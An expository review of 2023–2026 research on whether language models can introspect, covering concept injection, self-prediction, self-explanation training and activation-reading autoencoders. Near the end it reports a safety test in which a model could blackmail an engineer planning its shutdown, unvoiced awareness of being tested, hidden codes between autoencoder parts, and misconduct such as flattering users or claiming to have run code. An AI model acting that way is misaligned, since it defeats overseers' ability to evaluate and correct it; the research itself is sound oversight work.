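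Suppose the layer had only three activations, with the values (5, 1, 2) for bread and (2, 1, 3) on average for other words. The bread vector would be the difference, (3, 0, −1). Injecting it at strength 2 means adding (6, 0, −2) to the layer's current activations.

The experimenter then tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On some trials, the experimenter injects a vector, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the reply. A trial counts as a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own words.

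Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models success did not closely follow general ability. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

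Injections worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. When they were made in later layers, the model sometimes detected them too late. In one reply, it denied any injected thought, used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then reported the thought. The model often missed weak injections, while strong ones took over the reply, as when it claimed to see a speck of dust. In one failure, it added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after denying that it had detected anything.

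Another experiment resembles the one in which people defended a choice of photograph they had not made. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant the word. This mistake shows that the model's answer depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

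### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

Injecting a vector for "bread" into a model makes it more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has noticed the injection, so naming the concept correctly is weak evidence of introspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) therefore measured whether models noticed an injection separately from whether they named the concept. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. The ranges in the table cover results across layers and exclude incoherent replies.

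| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly read an injected thought, their wrong guesses should often have been close to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald then put the concept word in the model's previous reply as a clue. At one layer, the clue raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, and at every layer it helped naming more than noticing. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, correct naming fell sharply.

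They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human self-report.

At least one model may do more than guess. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports injecting 150 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. When told to give the first word that came to mind, the model gave the injected concept 3.3% of the time. It named the right concept 34.7% of the time when asked about injected thoughts, so most of its correct answers can't be explained by the injection making it more likely to say the word whatever the question. No other model that followed the instructions named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts.

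Injections can also bias a model toward answering yes. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen3-235B reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias explains only part of the result at that setting. At many other layers, it reported injections in another model as readily as in itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to this bias, because injections increased the model's tendency to say that humans can breathe underwater as much as its tendency to report an injection.

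A tendency to answer yes does not help a model identify where an injection happened. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept at one of ten words and asked which one. Three small models answered correctly more often than the 10% expected from guessing, but less often than 10% when the injected vector was random.

### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

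Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Text can also put a model into an unusual state, so they added trials in which the prompt told the model "You are obsessed with X" without altering its activations.

Singh and colleagues report that four open models often mistook manipulated text in the prompt for an injection. When the only answers allowed were that there had been an injection or that nothing had happened, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern. But both models also called many of the prompt trials injections, though neither answer was right for those trials. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly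 answered that nothing had happened.

This does not show that the models cannot introspect. A person can know that a tune is running through their head without knowing where they heard it. Likewise, a model told that it is obsessed with bread may well represent bread in its activations. If it then reports an injected thought about bread, its report is right about the state but wrong about the source. Singh and colleagues accept that noticing a state and knowing its source are different abilities. They conclude only that models could pass Lindsey's test through a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They could not run their version on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations.

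They also re-examined a test in which a model predicts labels that researchers calculated from its activations. In the version by Li Ji-An and colleagues, the model reads sentences about everyday conduct, such as one about telling a baby "I loved her" and one about telling her "I hated her". The researchers label each sentence according to where the model's activations fall along a chosen direction. After seeing some labelled examples, the model has to label new sentences.

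A model can succeed at this task without reading its own activations. If the direction separates kind acts from unkind ones, the model can succeed by noticing which sentences describe kind acts. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before any layer of the network had processed them, and the classifiers did as well as the models or better. They also made the direction arbitrary by shuffling the ethical labels used to find it. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. This drop removes the evidence that the models have access to their activations, but it does not prove that they lack it, because an arbitrary direction may simply be hard to learn from examples.

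### How a model comes to answer yes

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept vector. They first tested whether Gemma detects some vectors only because they push it towards answering "yes". Concept A's vector minus concept B's points in the opposite direction to B's minus A's, so if one pushes the model towards "yes", the other should push it away, and Gemma should report at most one of them. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma reported an injection both times.

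Macar and colleagues found that some components in the layers soon after the injection respond more strongly to larger disturbances. Different concepts activate different components, but these all suppress the same later components, which make the model answer "no" by default. A large enough disturbance therefore lets the model answer "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on other components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that noticing and naming are separate.

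Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported injected thoughts in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. Macar and colleagues followed another open model, OLMo, through its training stages. OLMo began to distinguish the two kinds of trial only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the topic of those answers made little difference.

Later training may also hide the ability, since it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations a direction associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights denied injections in its replies while its activations showed signs that it had detected them. Giving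 the model an explanation of how a model might introspect raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Vague, poetic and incorrect explanations had similar effects, according to *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, so the model probably did not learn how to introspect from the explanation.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and found that they could not report the changes. Comparing a model's answers from an altered and an unaltered run identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, no better than guessing. But probes detected the changes from the activations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and a model trained for the task reported them almost perfectly. The information was therefore present, but models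 without that training did not include it in their answers. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an injected pain state. The state changed a model's behaviour, but reports of pain were no more frequent than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reran many of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The most promising candidates for introspection are closed models, which only their developers can test in this way.

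### Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can also test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than outsiders do, without altering its activations. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compared models with one another on such tasks. In one, a model had to predict a specific word of its reply to a prompt, such as the fourth, without first writing the reply. In another, it had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after written reasoning.

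The models had no special training in predicting themselves, but on average they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning, so it was not simply reporting its first reaction.

However, Naphade and colleagues did not train the other models on the behaviour they had to predict, whereas the observers in Morris and colleagues' experiment saw every choice made by the person they were judging. Outside models might close the gap if they were also shown the behaviour. In separate work, though, models trained to predict themselves have kept an advantage over other models trained on the same behaviour.

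In 2025, Song and colleagues asked models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities that models assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Models learn from much the same text, so a judgement about grammar may come from knowledge they share.

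Song and colleagues also examined a report that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the model's answer followed the style of the text it had just written, whatever the real setting. Any reader could have used the same clue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

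### Whether privileged access is enough

People can agree on all these results and still disagree about whether the results show introspection. For Song and colleagues, a model introspects only if its reports about itself are more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same amount of computing or less. Naphade and colleagues count a model as introspective if it can directly and accurately work out some fact about its own policy. Neither definition requires a particular process inside the network. Concept injection provides privileged access by design, because nothing in the prompt reveals which trials include an injection.

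For introspection, Singh and colleagues also require that one of the model's states represent another. A model uses its activations for everything it does, so using them cannot be enough. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, it uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a state passes a threshold. The rule's reports would be accurate and caused by the state, but the rule would not monitor the state as such. The circuit in Gemma, where a large disturbance switches off a default "no", could be little more than a rule of this kind.

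This requirement is stricter than what some accounts of human self-knowledge demand. On one such account, people find out whether they believe it will rain by thinking about the weather, without inspecting a belief. Singh and colleagues accept that language models could more easily meet a definition of this kind. They object to the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states. They note that Lindsey did not make that claim, though the term "introspective awareness" suggests it.

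A threshold rule and a self-monitoring mechanism can give the same answers, so higher success rates alone cannot show which one a model uses. Singh and colleagues call for experiments in which the two would behave differently, backed by evidence from inside the network. For example, researchers might look for a component that represents having a thought about bread, separately from bread itself. Disabling that component should stop the model from reporting the thought without changing how likely it is to write about bread. Activating only that component should produce the report without any other sign of bread. Similar components should work for ordinary thoughts, which a mechanism that detects only unusual states would miss.

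If researchers found such components, the models would meet the stricter definition as well. If they found only an alarm and a separate mechanism that made the word "bread" more likely, people who require only privileged access could still call this introspection, but Singh and colleagues would not.

### From a planted concept to a strategy

A model that passed the stricter test would still be far from able to explain a strategy. In the injection experiments, the researcher picks a single concept, keeps it in the model's activations throughout the reply, and tells the model to look for an injected thought. The model only has to say yes and name the concept in a word or two. It often adds more, as when Opus 4.1 called an injected thought "overly intense", but Lindsey could not check such details and warns that the model may have made them up.

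An explanation of a strategy has to cover which states led to an action, how they combined, and what would have happened if they had been different. If the chess network Leela could report its internal states in the position where it undervalued the mating move on h7, it might correctly report states representing the queen, the h7 square and White's own pawn on g2. That report still would not reveal that the pawn lowered Leela's rating of the move, which researchers discovered by removing the pawn.

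Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between content and process applies here too. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that Claude can report when asked what it is thinking about. Claude is less able to report its other internal patterns, so it might name the concepts it was using but still have to guess how they led to its answer.

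## Training language models to explain their own behaviour, 2024 to 2026

Developers can add a stage of training that teaches a model to describe its own behaviour. They record what the model does, write questions about those records, and train it to give the right answers. If the model then answers new questions correctly, it may have privileged access to itself, or it may have learned only what an outsider could learn from the same records.

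In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained to predict its own behaviour uses anything beyond the records it was trained on. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour, and compared their predictions on new prompts. If both had learned only from the records, the first model should have no consistent advantage.

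### Predicting an answer without writing it

One question asks a model for the second character of the reply it would give if it had to continue the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model must answer at once, without first writing the continuation. Other questions ask whether it would continue a number sequence with an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers trained the models on six collections of prompts and tested them on six others.

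| Model to be predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. More training would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples.

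The researchers also changed a model's behaviour to test whether its predictions about itself would change too. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it to imitate 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the training. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

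Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, working out an answer such as "Fuji" in earlier layers and picking out its second letter, "u", in later ones. This would explain why the trained models failed on longer replies. They could not predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, any better than by always guessing the most common answer.

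Self-simulation is a limited kind of self-knowledge. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that a model can predict its output this way without being able to report what produced it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that differences between two models could produce an advantage in self-prediction without genuine introspection. For example, if Llama would continue the sentence about the summits with "Fuji" and GPT-4o would continue it with "Everest", each will predict its own answer better than the other model does, using only what it has learned about mountains.

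The advantage also disappeared when Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change Llama's answer. This was the question closest to explaining a cause. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama's susceptibility to hints was therefore partly predictable, but Llama had no better access to it than GPT-4o did.

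### Traits and preferences instilled by example

Researchers can also give a model a new trait and then ask the model about it, so that they know the right answer in advance. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices, or of insecure code. The examples never described the trait, but the models could describe it afterwards, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

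These reports show that a model can describe a tendency that nobody described to it. But Plunkett and colleagues note that training a model on risky choices might also teach it to call itself risk-seeking. The model would then describe itself correctly without examining anything about itself.

Plunkett and colleagues therefore instilled preferences that were much harder to guess. They invented 100 decision-makers with familiar names, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. Each kind of choice involved five features, and the researchers gave each one a random weight between −100 and 100. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

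Suppose Macbeth has the instilled weights in the table, which are invented for illustration. To score a flat, the experimenter scales each feature from 0 (the lowest value on offer) to 1 (the highest), multiplies it by its weight, and adds up the results. If one flat has the most light and quiet, another has the least, and they are otherwise identical, the bright, quiet flat scores 40 points less (40 − 80 = −40), so Macbeth chooses the dark, noisy one.

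| Feature | Instilled weight | Weight in the model's choices | Conventional report | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | −40 | 30 | −50 |
| Natural light | 40 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Quiet | −80 | −90 | 60 | −70 |
| Walkability | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

After training, the experimenter estimates the model's weights from its choices between new pairs of flats. In the example, these estimates correlate at 0.98 with the instilled weights, so the model has learned to choose as Macbeth would. In separate conversations, the experimenter asks the model how heavily it weighs each feature. The conventional report, which describes what an ordinary buyer wants, correlates at 0.29 with the weights estimated from the model's choices. The accurate report correlates at 0.93, even though none of its numbers is exactly right.

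Plunkett and colleagues calculated such correlations over all the characters and features together. In a second round, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had not instilled, so the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what each character would want.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
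|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights with choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports with choices, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports with choices, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense cannot explain the trained models' reports of their instilled weights. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the answers barely correlated with the trained models' choices (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models could not have inferred their weights from earlier answers either, because they made choices and reported weights in separate conversations. Their accuracy after the second round was close to that of the people choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' study.

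Common sense may still have helped the models with the new characters, whose preferences they had to imagine anyway. The researchers did not run a cross-model test and say they do not know whether the models were introspecting. Learning to make Macbeth's choices might also have taught the models to state his weights, without either ability depending on the other.

### Reports that become accurate late in training

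Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside a model to find out whether its choices and reports depend on the same components. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights and 64 layers. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, only on choices.

The model learned to follow the instilled weights long before it could report how it was choosing. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had an average correlation of 0.82 with the instilled weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting.

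Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapter's changes one layer at a time. In the later version of the model, both choices and reports depended on layers five or six places earlier than in the version after 1,000 steps. They suggest that the model can report a preference only if it stores it early enough for later layers to put it into words. A further experiment supports this, in which a smaller, 40-layer model reported its weights poorly when they trained all its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

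To compare choices and reports directly, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter added to the early version of the model and the other to the late version. All the adapted models made good choices, but only those based on the late version gave accurate reports. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. They scored the similarity of the two patterns on a scale where 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated. The average score was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

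These scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested whether the shared parts produce the adapter's effects on both tasks. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task returned. To recover the same share of that effect, the accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the others.

This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices partly share a cause, which Plunkett and colleagues' correlations could not show. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are inaccurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right weights without drawing on the process behind its choices. Every accurate reporter in this comparison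 was also built on the version that had trained for longer, so other effects of longer training may have contributed to the difference. In a second family of models, Google's Gemma 4, reports did not lag behind choices in the same way, but the one accurate reporter examined also depended on early layers.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour. Suppose a model answers A when a question comes with the hint "A", and B when it comes without the hint. The developer trains the model to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. By the end of training, the model may answer B with or without the hint, so the explanation it learned would no longer be true.

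Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations can adjust to changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and added a penalty for changing its ordinary answers, which reduced the changes but did not prevent them all. With hints, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour in 79% of the cases where the correct explanation had changed, though it had never been shown an explanation of that behaviour.

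The share was 82% when the model judged people's conduct from stories told in the first or third person, and 63% when it explained how a user's stated role affected whether it refused a request. Without the penalty, the effect reversed, and the model described its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

Guo and colleagues think the training explanations have to stay close enough to what the model currently does. To test this, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share fitted the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong at random. The effect appeared when at least 70% of the training explanations were right. At 60% or below, the model's own explanations became poor.

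The 70% figure is unlikely to be a general threshold. The researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agreed with the correct explanations for the original Qwen only 53% of the time. Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. An experiment with different learning rates also gave evidence against the researchers' hypothesis, so agreement is probably not the only condition.

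They used activation patching to test whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations. They took two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. They patched one question's activations into the other at many positions and measured how much each patch shifted the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is unsurprising, because the request for an explanation includes the whole original question, but the increase suggests that the model trained with the penalty uses more of the same computation for both.

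The model could also explain behaviour that its explanation training had not covered. The researchers taught it fixed answers to multiple-choice questions made of nonsense words, while training it to explain only its answers to ordinary questions. For 90.5% of the nonsense questions, it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers could do no better than chance.

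### Finding causes nobody planted

Hints and random weights are convenient because the experimenter knows the cause of the model's behaviour in advance, which nobody does when a model makes a strange mistake in a real conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for such causes by experiment. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another language model picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the results support the proposed explanation.

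In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs a and b, Gemma made this kind of mistake in only one of 30. The original names had misled Gemma, even though they don't affect what the code does.

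Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to test tools that read a model's activations and to train models to explain themselves. They used about 37,000 yes-or-no questions for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. Each question describes an edit to a prompt and asks whether it would change the model's behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points.

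They then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not covered. Each hint was either the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute or a suggested answer to an exam question. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the paper's error rates. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as an observer |
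|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

This training transferred to a new kind of task, whereas earlier training of this sort had mostly transferred between hint formats. But the larger model still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer. In three of the four rows, an outside model that read the same conversation did better than the trained model.

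### Answering "why" without a list of options

A yes-or-no question already names a possible cause, but someone who asks a model why it did something usually wants the model to find the cause. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained models to write out the explanations CHIVE had produced, including the experiments behind them.

They tested these models on the planted hints by asking each model why it had given its answers. A good explainer should mention the hint if it changed the answer and omit it otherwise. The smaller model did not improve, but the larger model's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.64 that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved as an observer.

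The researchers gave other language models the explanations for new CHIVE cases and asked the models to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weaker models but misled stronger ones, because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. The training material may be part of the problem. CHIVE measures the effect of each edit, but its written explanations go beyond these measurements, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be partly incorrect or to miss important causes.

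### Whether the model itself has an advantage

Karvonen and colleagues also ran the cross-model test. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same yes-or-no questions about Qwen, then trained both on questions about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had used the same two models and found that Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting Qwen's behaviour. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained both models to say whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Qwen was also better at predicting the effect of replacing some of its own activations (64.0% against Llama's 54.1%).

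In a third task, models had to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B's network. Llama 3.1 8B did better than a related model almost nine times its size, but an earlier Llama model of the same size and design did about as well. In general, the more closely a model's activations resembled those of Llama 3.1 8B, the better its descriptions were. The advantage may therefore come from similarity to the model being explained and not require any special relation between a model and itself.

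Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had not found one with hints either. They also suggest that it might appear with more training. A model first has to learn how the target usually behaves, which is quick if every question is about a hint but slow if the questions cover thousands of behaviours. Until then, it may not benefit from information that only it has.

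The length of the answers could also matter. In Li and colleagues' hint task, the model has to predict a single letter. If it can simulate itself, it can work out which letter it would choose without the hint and compare that with its choice with the hint. CHIVE's questions are about how often something happens in whole paragraphs of text, which a network cannot work out in one pass before it replies. This explanation fits the failures that Binder and colleagues found with film reviews and stories. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the effect was also weakest for refusals, the only one of the three tasks in which the model wrote free text. But answer length does not obviously explain Binder and colleagues' result with hints, and nobody has tested its effect by changing only the length.

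*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports an advantage with longer answers. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to play a second role, an observer that answers questions about the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and activations but is trained only to be accurate about it. They tested it on five kinds of misconduct, such as changing a moral judgement to please the user or claiming to have run code that the model never ran. The score is the chance that the observer rates a random conversation with the misconduct higher than a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. When the assistant received the same training without a separate role, and answered questions about itself as "I", it scored 0.877.

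The gap between the observer and the two larger models probably overstates the benefit of shared weights. Another outside model, which read the conversations but had no training on Qwen's behaviour, scored 0.828, well above the two that had trained on it. Those two may have been poor judges for reasons unrelated to shared weights. When the models could write out their reasoning before rating, the observer did only about as well as an outside model that read the same conversations.

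## Translating a network's internal activity into words, 2023 to 2026

All of these methods rely on a model's reports about itself. Researchers can instead record the model's activations and interpret them with a separate tool. This is most useful when they suspect that the model's reports would be incomplete.

### Lists of features and maps of influence

Researchers first tried to interpret a network one unit, or neuron, at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 Anthropic researchers tried to get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of features from a long list, with only a few active at any moment. They split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including some that responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

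For each token, a sparse autoencoder outputs a list of numbered features and their strengths. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or another language model reads the passages where it was most active and proposes a label, which may be wrong. The list is also incomplete, because the features add up only roughly to the original activations. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's version, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

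An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. Anthropic's researchers used these graphs to find the two parallel calculations behind 36 + 59. A graph does not explain why the attention heads passed on information from one word and not another, and it labels whatever the features miss as error. When the researchers replaced part of every layer in a small model with features, the altered model's output matched the original's only about half the time. A graph can also contain hundreds of features, and a researcher has to group and interpret them before anyone else can follow it.

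### From an activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to interpret activations in words. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token at one layer and describes them in a few paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activations.

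Nobody knows what a correct description would be, so training cannot compare the text with one. It uses the rebuilding error instead:

error = (h₁ − r₁)² + (h₂ − r₂)² + …

Here h₁, h₂, … are the original activations and r₁, r₂, … are the rebuilt ones. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its numbers closer to the originals, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors.

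Suppose a layer has three activations with values (3, 0, 1), and their averages over many texts are (1, 1, 1). If the reconstructor produces (2, 0, 1), the squared error is 1. Guessing the averages would give a squared error of 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. Using the description therefore reduces the error by four fifths, which gives a score of 0.8. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 over many activations.

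This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two parts could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text turned to gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on short summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for drifting from ordinary writing.

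The researchers looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the verbaliser learned from another model's guesses how to describe activations, and the researchers accept that this introduced biases they did not study carefully.

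### Editing a planned rhyme

In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", usually ending the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times. An earlier study had found the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing features.

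The researchers then tested whether this plan affected the rhyme. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two sets of activations to Opus's own at the line break. When they made this addition strong enough, Opus stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

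This is evidence that the description captured something that influences the rhyme. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Completely replacing the activations with those rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus's rhyme. Adding a direction related to mice could also make the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan.

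Another experiment avoids that last problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. Opus became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit replaced only the word for the reward, so it could not have worked by promoting a particular answer. But Opus's behaviour on this task depended on small details of the prompt, and the effect did not appear in the public version of the model.

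### Suspicions that a model does not mention

Developers test whether a model behaves safely by putting it in invented situations. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could use this to blackmail the engineer. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in a real situation. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. The autoencoder's description of the model's activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

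Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports results from a test of destructive behaviour during coding. In 16% of runs, descriptions of the model's internal activity showed signs of awareness that it was being tested, though the model never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and below 1% for real conversations with users.

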